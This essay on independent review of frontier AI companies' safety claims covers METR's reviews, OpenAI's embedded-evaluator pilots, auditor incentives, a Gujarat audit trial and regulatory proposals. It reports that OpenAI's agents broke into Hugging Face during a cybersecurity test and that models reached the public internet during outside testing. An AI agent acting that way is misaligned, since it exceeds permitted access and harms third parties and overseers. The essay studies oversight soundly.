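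The review was still valuable to the public, which previously had only Anthropic's word that the threshold was some way off. METR, an outside group that took no payment, said that the threshold may already have been crossed. But the public can't check METR's reasoning, just as it couldn't check Anthropic's.

### Reviews after an incident

Outsiders can also investigate after something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI gave outside evaluators access to investigate, and in August METR published its findings on how the agents behaved and worked together.

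An outside review after an incident is easier in some ways than judging a forecast of risk. The investigators know what happened and roughly where to look, and the company can no longer plausibly deny that there was a problem. But the review comes too late to prevent the harm, and it covers only incidents that somebody noticed.

Outside review can also depend on a few helpful people. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI later fired, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the attack. The case shows how easily evaluators can lose the person inside the company who knows their work best, though it does not show that his firing was related to the investigation.

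### How independent the reviewers are

METR takes no money from Anthropic for this work, but Anthropic chose METR, decided what it could see and controlled what it could publish. METR's reviews are therefore commissioned evaluations by the definitions used here. An evaluator that refuses payment has one less reason to please the company, but it still depends on the company for the access it needs to do the work.

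*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much an audit can establish. At the lowest, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The paper describes this as the peak of current practice. At AAL-2, auditors have more access to private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

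METR's 2025 review looks like AAL-1 because it depended so heavily on the checklist. The eleven weeks at Anthropic were probably closer to AAL-2. Even then, METR's agreement that risk was low did not rule out that the company had hidden something.

The paper also proposes sensible rules that would make auditors disclose their financial relationships, prevent companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the research laboratory Transluce, which would all gain from a larger market for outside reviews but would also be subject to the restrictions.

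OpenAI has been fairly open about the terms it offers assessors. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and that the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI offers to pay all assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. The contract excerpts it published are stricter than this summary suggests. They make the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract confidential, and require written approval before any publication.

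A fee that doesn't depend on the result prevents the crudest kind of influence, but an assessor may still worry about losing the next contract. If the work brings in $500,000 a year and a critical report would lower the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%, criticism would cost the assessor $150,000 on average, even without a bribe or threat. The company's power to approve "factual accuracy" is also a greater risk than its power to protect secrets, because the company and the assessor may disagree about what the facts are.

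Outside evaluators also often get too little time, information and access to the model, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Embedding evaluators inside the companies, as Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September, is supposed to fix this. Sam Altman had promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would take part in a pilot.

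Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one such review. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a few models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any request for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce acknowledges that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

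Under the most important condition, Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results about it. The public will therefore learn nothing from this pilot about internally used models, the kind Apollo's argument concerns. But a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted report, so somebody outside management will see the findings.

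Critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but pointed out that the programme did not meet the promise. That assessment seems right, especially since OpenAI let the groups in voluntarily.

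The pilots do let reviewers explain the limits of their work, and this should become standard. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked inside OpenAI for four months and had a similar right. In the disclosure games described earlier, a seller is protected by staying silent because buyers don't know whether it has anything to disclose. When a refusal is published, readers know there is something to disclose and can draw their own conclusions.

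Even generous access doesn't guarantee a useful result, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator could spend months reading internal documents and write much the same report whatever they contained. Access produces evidence only if some possible finding would have changed the verdict. METR made a similar point in 2025, when it asked Anthropic to specify what evidence would have reversed its conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building the whole evaluation around specific claims that evaluators try to confirm or refute.

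### What happened when auditors stopped working for the factory

AI has no experiment on what happens when somebody else chooses and pays the auditor, but environmental regulation does. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half kept the usual system, in which the plant picked and paid its auditor. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

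1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

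The plants also responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly the difference between the median plant and one that is cleaner than 58% of plants. This modest effect shows that honest auditing can change what companies do as well as what they report.

The auditors in the old system were also outsiders, so hiring someone from another organisation was not enough to produce honest reports. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. Random assignment may have mattered less than the auditors knowing that somebody might repeat their measurements.

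The Gujarat result is hard to apply to AI companies. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again, but nobody can easily recheck an estimate of the risk that a model will deceive its developer. Gujarat also had many plants and auditors, whereas only a few groups can assess the most advanced models, and all of them know the companies well. METR and Apollo have reputations for caring about AI safety, which a pollution auditor may lack. The trial is therefore a strong reason to worry about auditors whom developers choose and pay, but it is not evidence that existing reviewers falsify anything.

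Some parts of the reform could still work for reviews of AI developers' safety claims. A central fund could pay evaluators, and a second group could recheck a random share of their work. If an evaluator would gain $50,000 from a falsely flattering report but lose $1 million in future business if caught, it would lose money on average by writing one when the chance of detection is above 5%.

### Who should choose the auditor

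Proposals for AI differ mainly in who would take over these decisions from the developer.

| Reviewer | Who usually chooses it | Who usually pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired auditor | The developer | The developer | Wants the next contract |
| Licensed verifier | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | Competes for customers |
| Insurer | The developer, when it buys cover | The developer, through premiums | Can't lose more than it owns |
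| Government tester | The government | Taxpayers | Political aims and limited staff |

American lawmakers have given the most attention to licensed verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how the state would set safety goals and license private organisations to certify that developers meet them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such verifiers. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company defend itself in court. A California bill that would have offered stronger legal protection failed.

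Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than an agency would, and that competition will improve their standards. AI Frontiers replies that verifiers would compete for the approval of the companies they certify. A state could counter this pressure by withdrawing the licence of a verifier that is too lenient, but it would first have to detect the leniency, which in Gujarat took repeat measurements.

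AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk loses its own money, so it has a good reason to send competent inspectors. This should work for ordinary harms, such as a model deleting a customer's data, but it works less well for catastrophes. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion, and each year there is a one in a thousand chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million, because it goes bankrupt after paying the first 1%. Its inspectors would therefore have far too little reason to worry about the worst cases.

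Government testers don't depend on the developer's fees and can use classified information, but they may have other aims, such as CAISI's interest in American competitiveness. A company's own trustees could also choose the reviewer. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the August report but had not done so. Such a request would take the choice of reviewer away from the managers who wrote the report, but not from the company.

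Existing laws mostly require developers to describe their own work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires those reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Gujarat trial suggests that the value of those audits will depend heavily on who picks the auditors and whether anyone checks their work.

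The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not define the word. A company could therefore argue that six weeks with selected documents is enough, and an evaluator would find little in the code to support an objection.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. A rich company can afford embedded evaluators more easily than a small one, but the plan would also give the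 government power over Anthropic's own training. A legal duty would also stop any company from quietly narrowing a voluntary promise.

### Secrecy, security and skill

Developers have serious reasons for limiting what outsiders see. Anthropic told METR that its redactions in November were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible safety concern as well as a commercial one, because details of how AI speeds up research could help other companies do the same. But the public can't tell which redacted passages raise that concern. METR has endorsed Anthropic's redactions in the past. Giving a regulator or an independent board the full text would limit the damage when a company hides too much.

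Outside access can also create security risks. NTIA warned in 2024 that it could expose trade secrets, weaken a company's controls against misuse and reveal private data. OpenAI has since disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during tests by outsiders. In one of them, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure what the model could do. Such tests need careful controls, but keeping outsiders away would not remove the danger, because the attack on Hugging Face happened during one of OpenAI's own tests.

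Evaluators also have secrets, such as their test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that any workable system has to protect both sides, which Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot is meant to do. The pilot's technology suits tests with fixed questions, but it would help much less with a review like METR's, where evaluators have to read documents, follow up on odd answers and talk to staff.

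Developers also argue that outsiders can't get a model to perform as well as its makers can, and OpenAI stresses how much performance depends on the harness. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its downloadable gpt-oss models would become if a criminal retrained them. It did the retraining itself and asked outsiders to review its methods, because few organisations outside the big AI companies have the necessary equipment and expertise. It published which of the reviewers' suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

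That was a reasonable arrangement for an expensive experiment, but it left the company in charge of the result. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, so a developer that considers outsiders less skilled should help them get higher scores rather than cite their low ones as reassurance. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that METR had good enough access to match the best performance the company had seen internally.

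Insiders' tests can also be incomplete. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 often failed at tasks longer than tens of minutes. METR replied that the published tests had not tried a much more expensive harness, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. It said such a harness might make the model reliable on many hour-long software tasks, though it did not think this would make Opus 4 dangerous.
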